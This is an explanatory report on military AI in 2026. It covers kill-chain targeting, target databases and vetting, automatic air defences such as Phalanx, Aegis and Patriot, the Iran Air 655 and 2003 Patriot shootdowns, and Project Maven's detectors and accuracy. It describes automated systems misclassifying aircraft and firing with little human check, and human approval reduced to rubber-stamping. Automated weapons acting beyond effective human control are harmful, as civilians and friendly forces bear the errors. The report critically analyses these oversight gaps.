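# AI in military command, intelligence analysis and satellite surveillance in 2026: what is deployed and where oversight is missing

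## Strike decisions and human control: the basic concepts

Armed forces have used computers to plan attacks for decades, but machine learning, which is software that works out patterns from examples, is newer. Militaries now use it to pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, summarise intelligence and steer drones in the last seconds of flight. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has been the fullest test of such software yet. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days. At that pace, it matters a great deal which parts of the work people still do and whether they can do them properly.

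### One strike in six steps

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's general doctrine on targeting, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a hypothetical case, a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves an army depot at night and parks beside some warehouses at the edge of a town.

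Finding a launcher truck starts with satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and reports from people on the ground. Planners have already marked areas where launchers might be hidden, so the sensors cover those first. Computer vision, machine-learning software that detects and labels objects in images, draws a box round the truck and labels it "launcher" with a confidence score. An analyst then decides whether to treat the detection as urgent, pass it to slower planning, keep looking or drop it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his people often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software helps most obviously with this shortage. In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says it saves up to 90% of analysts' time, though the ministry is describing its own programme and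 gives no figure for false alarms.

To fix the launcher, intelligence officers have to positively identify it, obtain coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, and estimate how long it will stay. Staff point a second sensor at it and compare the result with the intercepted signals. Software can align the feeds and compute the coordinates. But a second image may not reveal a misidentification, because a crane truck that resembles a launcher in one image may well resemble one in the next.

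Tracking means keeping the truck in view. Software can follow it from frame to frame, and staff decide which aircraft to keep on it rather than on other jobs. If the truck disappears into a tunnel, they usually have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

The main decision comes in the fourth step, confusingly also called "target". Operations staff and a military lawyer check that the launcher is a lawful target and that the commander's orders cover it. They look for protected sites nearby, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Software can rank the launcher against other targets, pair it with an available aircraft and draw the blast radius over the warehouses. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the regional command's threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

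Engaging means sending the order and firing. The aircrew and their controllers keep checking the identification until the end, because a bus may pull up beside the truck. Software can transmit the order and guide the weapon. To assess the strike, analysts compare images from before and after, using software that flags the changes. A commander then decides whether to attack again. Under US doctrine, commanders generally do not order a second strike based on the first rough damage estimate, except after a confirmed miss.

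AI mainly makes this process faster. According to the Ukrainian ministry, coordinating a fire mission by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, and AI shortens each stage without replacing any. The wish to save time is older than AI, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2018 that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons might complete the whole chain after a much shorter approval process.

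A strike involves more than a single decision. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, splits the same six steps into 28 functions, 15 of which come before the "target" step begins. The paper notes that engineers often leave the riskier functions to people. An officer who approves the strike on the launcher therefore relies on many earlier judgements (this is a vehicle, it is a launcher, it is the same one as an hour ago), and software may have made several of them.

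### Target lists and the checks on them

The launcher is a dynamic target because staff found it too late to put it in the plan. The depot it came from is a deliberate target, which staff chose and reviewed in advance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed objects and "dynamic" with moving ones. A convoy can be a deliberate target if planners know its habits and schedule an attack on it, and a building that nobody had noticed until this morning is a dynamic target. US forces apply the same general standards to both, but may know less about a dynamic target when they fire. Deliberate targets also carry a risk, because the facts can change between the review and the strike.

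Those facts are kept in a target database, the official record of sites from which staff develop targets. The main American one is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It covers installations, military units, equipment and population centres worldwide, and its contents are copied across hundreds of nodes on networks with different levels of secrecy. Each entry has an identifying number. When a planner opens the electronic folder on the depot, a web service assembles it from these records. Because everyone uses the same records, they also share any errors in them. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a particular code can change the controlled part of the database, and other users submit a request for a correction.

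Countries also build such records before a war. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets ahead of a conflict. US forces host, manage and partly automate their targeting work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines sensor data, builds targets and assigns weapons.

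In the American system, two easily confused checks are available before the depot becomes a target. Vetting checks whether the building really is a depot and whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Specialists from agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency contribute to it. Validation checks whether, if it is a depot, law and orders permit an attack and the attack would serve the commander's aims. A lawyer's opinion on validation can be sound even when the building has been misidentified, because the opinion relies on the description in the file.

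Vetting is also the check that a commander can skip. In a 2016 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advised against going without it. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a passage, printed in bold in the manual, on the strategic damage that careless target development can do. The 2018 doctrine is less emphatic and makes vetting optional. The commander asks for it where a target seems at high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies and take attention from the doubtful cases. But this approach only catches errors that somebody already suspects, since a commander has no reason to request vetting when a wrong record looks routine.

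The no-strike list records sites that the law or a force's own rules protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. It is separate from every list of targets. A site can lose its protection, for instance if soldiers store weapons in a school, and a senior commander may then approve an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is quite strict about protected sites inside military bases. Staff must assume that a clinic on the depot's grounds is still a clinic unless they confirm otherwise, and must give it its own outline and entry in MIDB.

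So the no-strike list lives in the same database as the targets, and it protects only what somebody has entered. The 2015 rules do set a limit on the age of images. Before a strike, commands should make sure that the images behind the estimate of civilian harm are no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. A footnote adds that this limit implies no schedule for refreshing the database itself. (These are the rules as they stood between 2015 and 2018, and later editions may differ.)

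### What the law asks of a reviewer

Whoever reviews a strike has three duties under the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

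A database lookup cannot settle any of these. A building that shelters troops can be a military objective but may stop being one when they leave, so the reviewer has to know how it is used now, while the file describes how it was used in the past. Proportionality requires judging how much a military gain is worth. Software can estimate casualties, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone to decide on a strike that endangers civilians.

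### Kinds of system and kinds of control

People often use "AI weapon" for three different things. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which a machine carries out the response that programmers specified for a given condition. A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify all targeting automation as decision support. They want commanders to automate where they can, but warn staff not to rely on the machine for expertise they should have themselves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems.

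How capable the software is does not determine which of these categories it belongs to. A land mine contains no AI, yet once a soldier has laid it, it goes off without anyone choosing the victim. A very capable language model (an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents) is still decision support if it only proposes targets to an officer. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is sensible but fragile, because if officers approve whatever the system proposes, it has gone from support to control with no change to its software.

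The usual vocabulary for human control has the same weakness. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are tired or looking at another screen, an on-the-loop system still attacks, while an in-the-loop system does not. Ukraine's defence ministry describes its own approach as human in the loop, with a person taking the final decision to engage. But the phrase only establishes that someone has to press a button, not what that person knew or whether they could have said no.

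Four conditions determine whether an approval is real control or a formality. The first is enough time to check the information as well as read it. Stanley's figure for Iran averages about one target every three minutes, round the clock. That average doesn't measure how long any officer spent on a strike, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before.

The reviewer also needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation, how old that evidence is, and anything that contradicts it. An officer who sees only "launcher, 94%" can confirm little more than that the software produced a label.

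The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a strike and a realistic chance of using it, without having to meet a quota or risk their career. The agencies that vet American targets can raise doubts, but their answers do not limit a commander's authority to attack.

The last condition is answerability, which means that an identifiable person has to account for the decision afterwards, using records. US rules are fairly good as written. They make the commander of the joint force ultimately responsible for validating targets and require staff to document the result in MIDB. But that record may not show who accepted the software's label for the truck three steps earlier.

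A reviewer who has all four can still approve a bad target, because people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which researchers call automation bias. Without the four, even a sceptical officer has little basis for judging the target.

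## Air defences and homing weapons that fire by themselves, from the 1970s to now

Air-defence crews had to judge a computer's output under time pressure decades before machine learning. By the 1970s navies faced missiles that could arrive faster than a crew could discuss them, so engineers wrote rules that let a gun or launcher fire without a separate order for each target. All of this software followed written rules and did not learn from examples, but some of the weapons already counted as autonomous once a crew had switched them on.

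### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that is a warship's last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates the first installation to 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. The Navy calls it the only deployed close-in weapon that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then check whether it was destroyed, all by itself, though the Dutch Goalkeeper gun does much the same.

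A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures each object's distance, bearing and speed. The computer then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether its course would bring it to the ship or near enough to turn and hit it. An object that meets these tests is classed as a threat. The computer has no picture of a missile to compare with the track, so a friendly aircraft that flew the same way could be classed as a threat too.

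If the track passes, a second radar locks on, the computer works out where the target will be when the bullets arrive, and the gun fires. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the next stage as a closed loop, in which the radar follows both the outgoing bullets and the target. The computer repeatedly measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it, until the target breaks up or turns away. The system then resumes its search.

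The gun is effective only within about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that distance in about five seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound takes just over two. An officer could not read a screen, ask a question and approve the shot in that time, let alone for two missiles at once. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun also empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

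So the crew decides beforehand when to put the gun in automatic, and keeps a manual override. With slower targets, a person has time to look. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes automatic fire against missiles and aircraft, but a man-in-the-loop arrangement for speedboats and helicopters. *Last line of defense*, published by the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer Block 1B version where operators visually identify a target before engaging it.

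### Longer range, more choice

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its missiles have a much longer range than a gun, which gives the crew more time and more choice about how much to automate. A person orders each launch in the more manual settings, but in the most automatic one the system fires at any track that meets rules the crew entered beforehand, unless somebody stops it.

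Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard well. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

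When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to that mode during the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for a person to run each step. The mode appeared to work, and the Army came to trust it far more than Hawley thought it deserved.

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, estimates where each rocket will land. An unguided rocket flies a predictable arc, so the computer can do this once the radar has tracked it briefly. Interceptors are fired only at rockets that threaten an area the military has chosen to protect. Public accounts differ on how far soldiers approve individual launches. US forces had already applied the same principle in 2003, when they left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to fall, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard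 Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Harpy is an offensive weapon that Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. It is a loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. When its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in its library, it dives on the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of radar, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

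### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. A person gave the firing order, and the ship's system had correct data on the airliner throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven-minute incident from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

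The Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats, with one of its guns out of action, when the Airbus took off from an airfield used by both airlines and the military. The airliner climbed normally inside its air corridor, and its transponder sent the same civilian code throughout the flight. But after selecting the airliner's track, an operator on the Vincennes left the identification equipment's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground probably reached the ship, and the operator attached it to the airliner. The crew labelled the track an F-14 fighter.

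The system showed the aircraft climbing to around 13,000 feet, but a petty officer then reported over the internal circuit that it was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone already convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude.

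There were chances to catch the mistake. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The commanding officer of the nearby USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. But Rogers was mostly occupied with the boats, and he decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. Nobody can prove either view, but Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles for lack of supporting evidence, which favours Crist's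 view.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. This is a weak argument for more automation. As Crowe pointed out, nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and an automatic rule against unidentified aircraft closing on the ship could have killed the same people. The investigators instead asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens in front of the captain, and to find a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected track.

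### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the Vincennes the crew misread a system that was right. In Iraq, Patriot crews believed a system that was wrong.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars such as Patriot's own. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado could therefore meet them. The report also found that the aircraft's identification transponder had a fault that the cockpit didn't show, and that the battery lacked the codes for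 a second, unencrypted identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew was cut off from the wider air picture.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but counted the fault as one of eight contributory factors.

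Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to a CENTCOM summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

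Hawley, who examined the incidents for the Army, describes the order differently, and his account suggests that a precaution added after the first accident helped cause the second. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired, but left the batteries in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, this made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed on the F/A-18.

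US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to engage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. A system that wrongly fires on about one friendly flight in 20,000 would produce this record, because even a rare error makes up a large share of the shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

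Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but this didn't find its way into operator training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills". Officials conceded at an Army briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice.

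### What is still in service

All five systems are still in use in 2026. Manufacturers and armed forces publish little about their current software, so the changes below are only the known ones.

| System | Operators include | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | US, British, Japanese and Australian navies | Infrared camera and visual identification by operators, from 1999 |
| Aegis | US, Japanese, South Korean, Spanish, Norwegian and Australian navies | Successive software versions and wider missile-defence functions |
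| Patriot | United States, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine | New software after 2003, and a later release meant partly to improve identification |
| Iron Dome | Israel | Upgrades against drones, cruise missiles and larger salvos |
| Harpy | Israel; buyers have included China and India | A later version that detects a wider range of radar frequencies |

Patriot's procedures changed more visibly than its software. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still had to approve every shot in 2017. Instructors began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. PDB-8, the later software in the table, entered operational testing in September 2016, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades,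 particularly when events did not go as scripted.

Aegis software has improved since the Vincennes shootdown in 1988, but it still needs a crew that understands what it is looking at. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one, whose two aviators ejected, and narrowly missing the other. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting service. The crew mistook the downed jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a 152-page Navy investigation that found the shootdown entirely avoidable and cited rushed training, failed equipment and habitual miscommunication.

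Fighter pilots also shoot down friendly aircraft, so automation doesn't explain all such losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti jet probably shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss of an F-16 on 4 December to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

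### A small area, and only objects?

Supporters of automatic air defences usually argue that these systems pose little danger to people because they protect a small area and shoot at objects. This is mostly true of Phalanx on a ship at sea. Its range is short, its main targets carry no people, and waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

This argument is much less convincing for Aegis and Patriot. Their missiles reach tens of kilometres or more, and the "objects" they hit in 1988 and 2003 were aircraft carrying a total of 293 people. Calling a target an object assumes that it has been classified correctly, and these aircraft had been misclassified.

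The land version of Phalanx exposes another gap. The US Army wanted it to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, the wider system in 2007 responded to an incoming round by setting off warning lights, authorising the gun to fire and sending an armed drone to kill whoever had launched the round. The argument covers shooting down a mortar shell over a base but not hunting the people who fired it, even though both responses start from the same radar detection.

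Lack of time justifies automatic fire better than the word "defensive" does. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because people trying to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divide the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps of the kill chain. Their simulated scenarios range from human decisions under low stress to full automation under high stress. But the need for speed doesn't make a classification more accurate. The harm from automation also depends on how many harmless things could meet the firing rules, and a crowded air corridor contains far more of them than the last mile of sea in front of a warship.

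Of the five, Harpy fits the usual defence least well. It does attack objects, and a military radar's signal is arguably a more reliable clue than an outline on a screen. But it searches a wide area for hours, and the signal doesn't show who is standing beside the antenna or living in the building underneath. Its crew therefore has to judge the likely harm to civilians before knowing where the weapon will strike. Harop, a later Israeli munition, has a camera and an operator who can call off the attack, which restores some of that judgement. Drones with learned target recognition, now in use in Ukraine, instead look for things that resemble a target and don't need it to emit a signal.

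## Project Maven, 2017 to 2025: from drone video to targeting software

In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to get software that would learn from examples to recognise objects in drone video. The air-defence computers on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries had compared each track with rules that engineers had written. Nobody could write such rules for drone video, because a truck looks different depending on the angle, the light and the tree cover.

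### More video than anyone could watch

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than the military's trained analysts could watch. Some round-the-clock footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

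Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, raises the possibility that Manson's military sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Many of the book's details are unflattering, however.

The programme's first chief was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who had tried to track al-Qaeda in Afghanistan with Excel tables and PowerPoint diagrams. To win support in the Pentagon, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project.

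Work wanted AI to do more than relieve tired analysts. He was worried about China's military and saw AI as a step towards autonomy, both in drones and in what he called "autonomy at rest", a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control. But the launch memo mentioned only drone video, and for several years even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting", as Manson told The Wire China. Some of Maven's founders intended from the start that it would go from watching video to choosing targets, though from outside it seems to have drifted into that role.

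### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Cukor wanted Google to supply the detection algorithms and a map display where officers could click a dot to get its coordinates. In 2018 Google's employees found out about the work and protested. The company decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that promise less than seven years later.

Google left Maven more slowly than headlines suggested. Its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them for Maven until Apple bought the company in early 2020.

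Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, for the map display. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse data, not make a user interface, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The company then built a pilot over about six months, in competition with others, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Some colleagues accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denies.

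People often use "Maven" for both the programme and Palantir's software. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon produced the detection algorithms, while Palantir built the platform that displays the algorithms' output alongside other intelligence. If the software fails to detect a tank, the fault may therefore be in an algorithm that Palantir didn't make.

### How a detector learns

To train a detector, people draw a box round each object in still frames from video and label it "truck", "person" and so on. The detector, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and labels for the same frames. A training program measures how far these are from the human ones and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across many thousands of frames, so the detector learns to recognise objects without anyone specifying features such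 as wheels.

After training, the detector runs on new video and gives each box a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms.

The quality of the labels limits the quality of the result. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images, but they were inconsistent and sometimes so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms later took over the work, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

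Maven's algorithms first reached the field in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. They worked badly. The software assessed each frame separately, so a truck might pass the detection threshold in one frame but not the next, making the box around it flicker. The algorithms also picked up irrelevant objects. The analysts found this distracting and disconnected the software, Manson writes.

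A contractor who understood drone screening then went to work beside the analysts and persuaded them to try again. They had to settle details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, according to Kraus. A detector with that error rate can be useful if it only prompts an analyst to look again, but it is dangerous if the analyst treats its label as an identification.

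### Why it fails somewhere new

Maven's early training data came mostly from the Middle East and Africa. When US forces tried the algorithms in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. A detector learns whatever separates objects from the background in its training frames, so one trained on desert footage may rely on the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale sand, which doesn't help in a forest.

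In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Companies retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, and the scores began to recover. But retraining took time, and commanders most want the algorithms' speed in the opening days of a war.

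Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can drop below 30% in terrain like western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change even a familiar landscape. Camouflage deliberately creates a similar mismatch by breaking up the outline the detector learned. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

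The confidence score may not reflect any of this. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting AI, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. An officer who sees "launcher, 94%" therefore needs to know whether anyone has tested the detector in similar terrain and weather.

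### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures describe algorithms that are now at least two years old, so they don't measure the accuracy of what US forces used in 2026.

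They are also hard to interpret, because one percentage can't measure both missed objects and false alarms. Suppose a detector searches an area with 100 missile launchers and 9,900 ordinary trucks. It finds 60 of the launchers but also mislabels 1% of the trucks, or 99, as launchers. It has found 60% of the launchers, but only 38% of the objects it labels as launchers really are launchers. An officer deciding whether to fire cares much more about the second figure than the first, which is useful to an analyst deciding where to look.

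Comparisons with human accuracy are also unreliable. Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for how accurate people are. Its members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can scan far more territory than people can and then pass what it finds to a person to check. That is a good argument about searching, but it doesn't help much when someone has to identify an object already on the screen.

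No newer overall accuracy figure seems to be public. Officials have instead given figures for speed. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and the resulting algorithms recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But a drop of sea spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt the tracking, and Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. Current detectors are probably better than those of 2024, since the field has advanced quickly, but nobody outside the military can tell by how much.

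### From a box on a screen to a strike

In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Maven could do more than label video. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test one summer evening at the corps's base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, marked a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. Once they did, the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, credits this exercise series, called Scarlet Dragon, with developing the Maven Smart System.

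Before the Maven Smart System, staff worked across eight or nine separate systems. An analyst might find an object in one, look up signals intelligence in another and retype the coordinates into a third. The new software let staff do these jobs on one map. By 2024, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources.

Artificial Bureaucracy's essay *Kill chain* reconstructs the next steps from product demonstrations, conference talks and military training material. The launcher truck parked beside the warehouses, for example, appears on the map inside a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. Three clicks turn it into a formal detection and put it on a board much like the ones office teams use to manage projects. Each column is a stage of the targeting process, and the target moves from left to right as staff complete the stages.

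The software then ranks the available weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare options by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, and the package goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system. Presumably some users already have the authority to approve it themselves. Staff can watch the result on the same screen.

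People still make the final decision to strike, but they do less of the work before it. When Manson studied the process in 2023 and 2024, its designers counted six points at which a person took part. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of them, and that at one the person was becoming a supervisor. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

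Artificial Bureaucracy argues that the old delays were useful because people noticed contradictions as they worked. The argument has some merit, but manual handling also caused errors. In Afghanistan in 2001, a targeting device ran out of battery while US forces were calling in a strike. When it came back on, it had reset to its own position, and the strike hit the Americans who had called it. Merging the systems removes some chances to copy a number wrongly, but also some of the people who might have asked why a target was on the list.

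The usual evidence for the system's success is that a team of about 20 matched the output of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS cites this comparison and also asserts that the software speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the comparison measures output, not mistakes, and the team of 20 was working in an exercise rather than a war. The 2003 operation is also an odd standard for quality. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target because the intelligence was wrong, even though the bombs were precise.

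By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which gives each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per decision. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the head of the NGA, later said Maven could already reach this rate, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Rejecting an obvious false alarm may well take a few seconds, but nobody can find out in 72 seconds whether the record on a building is ten years old.

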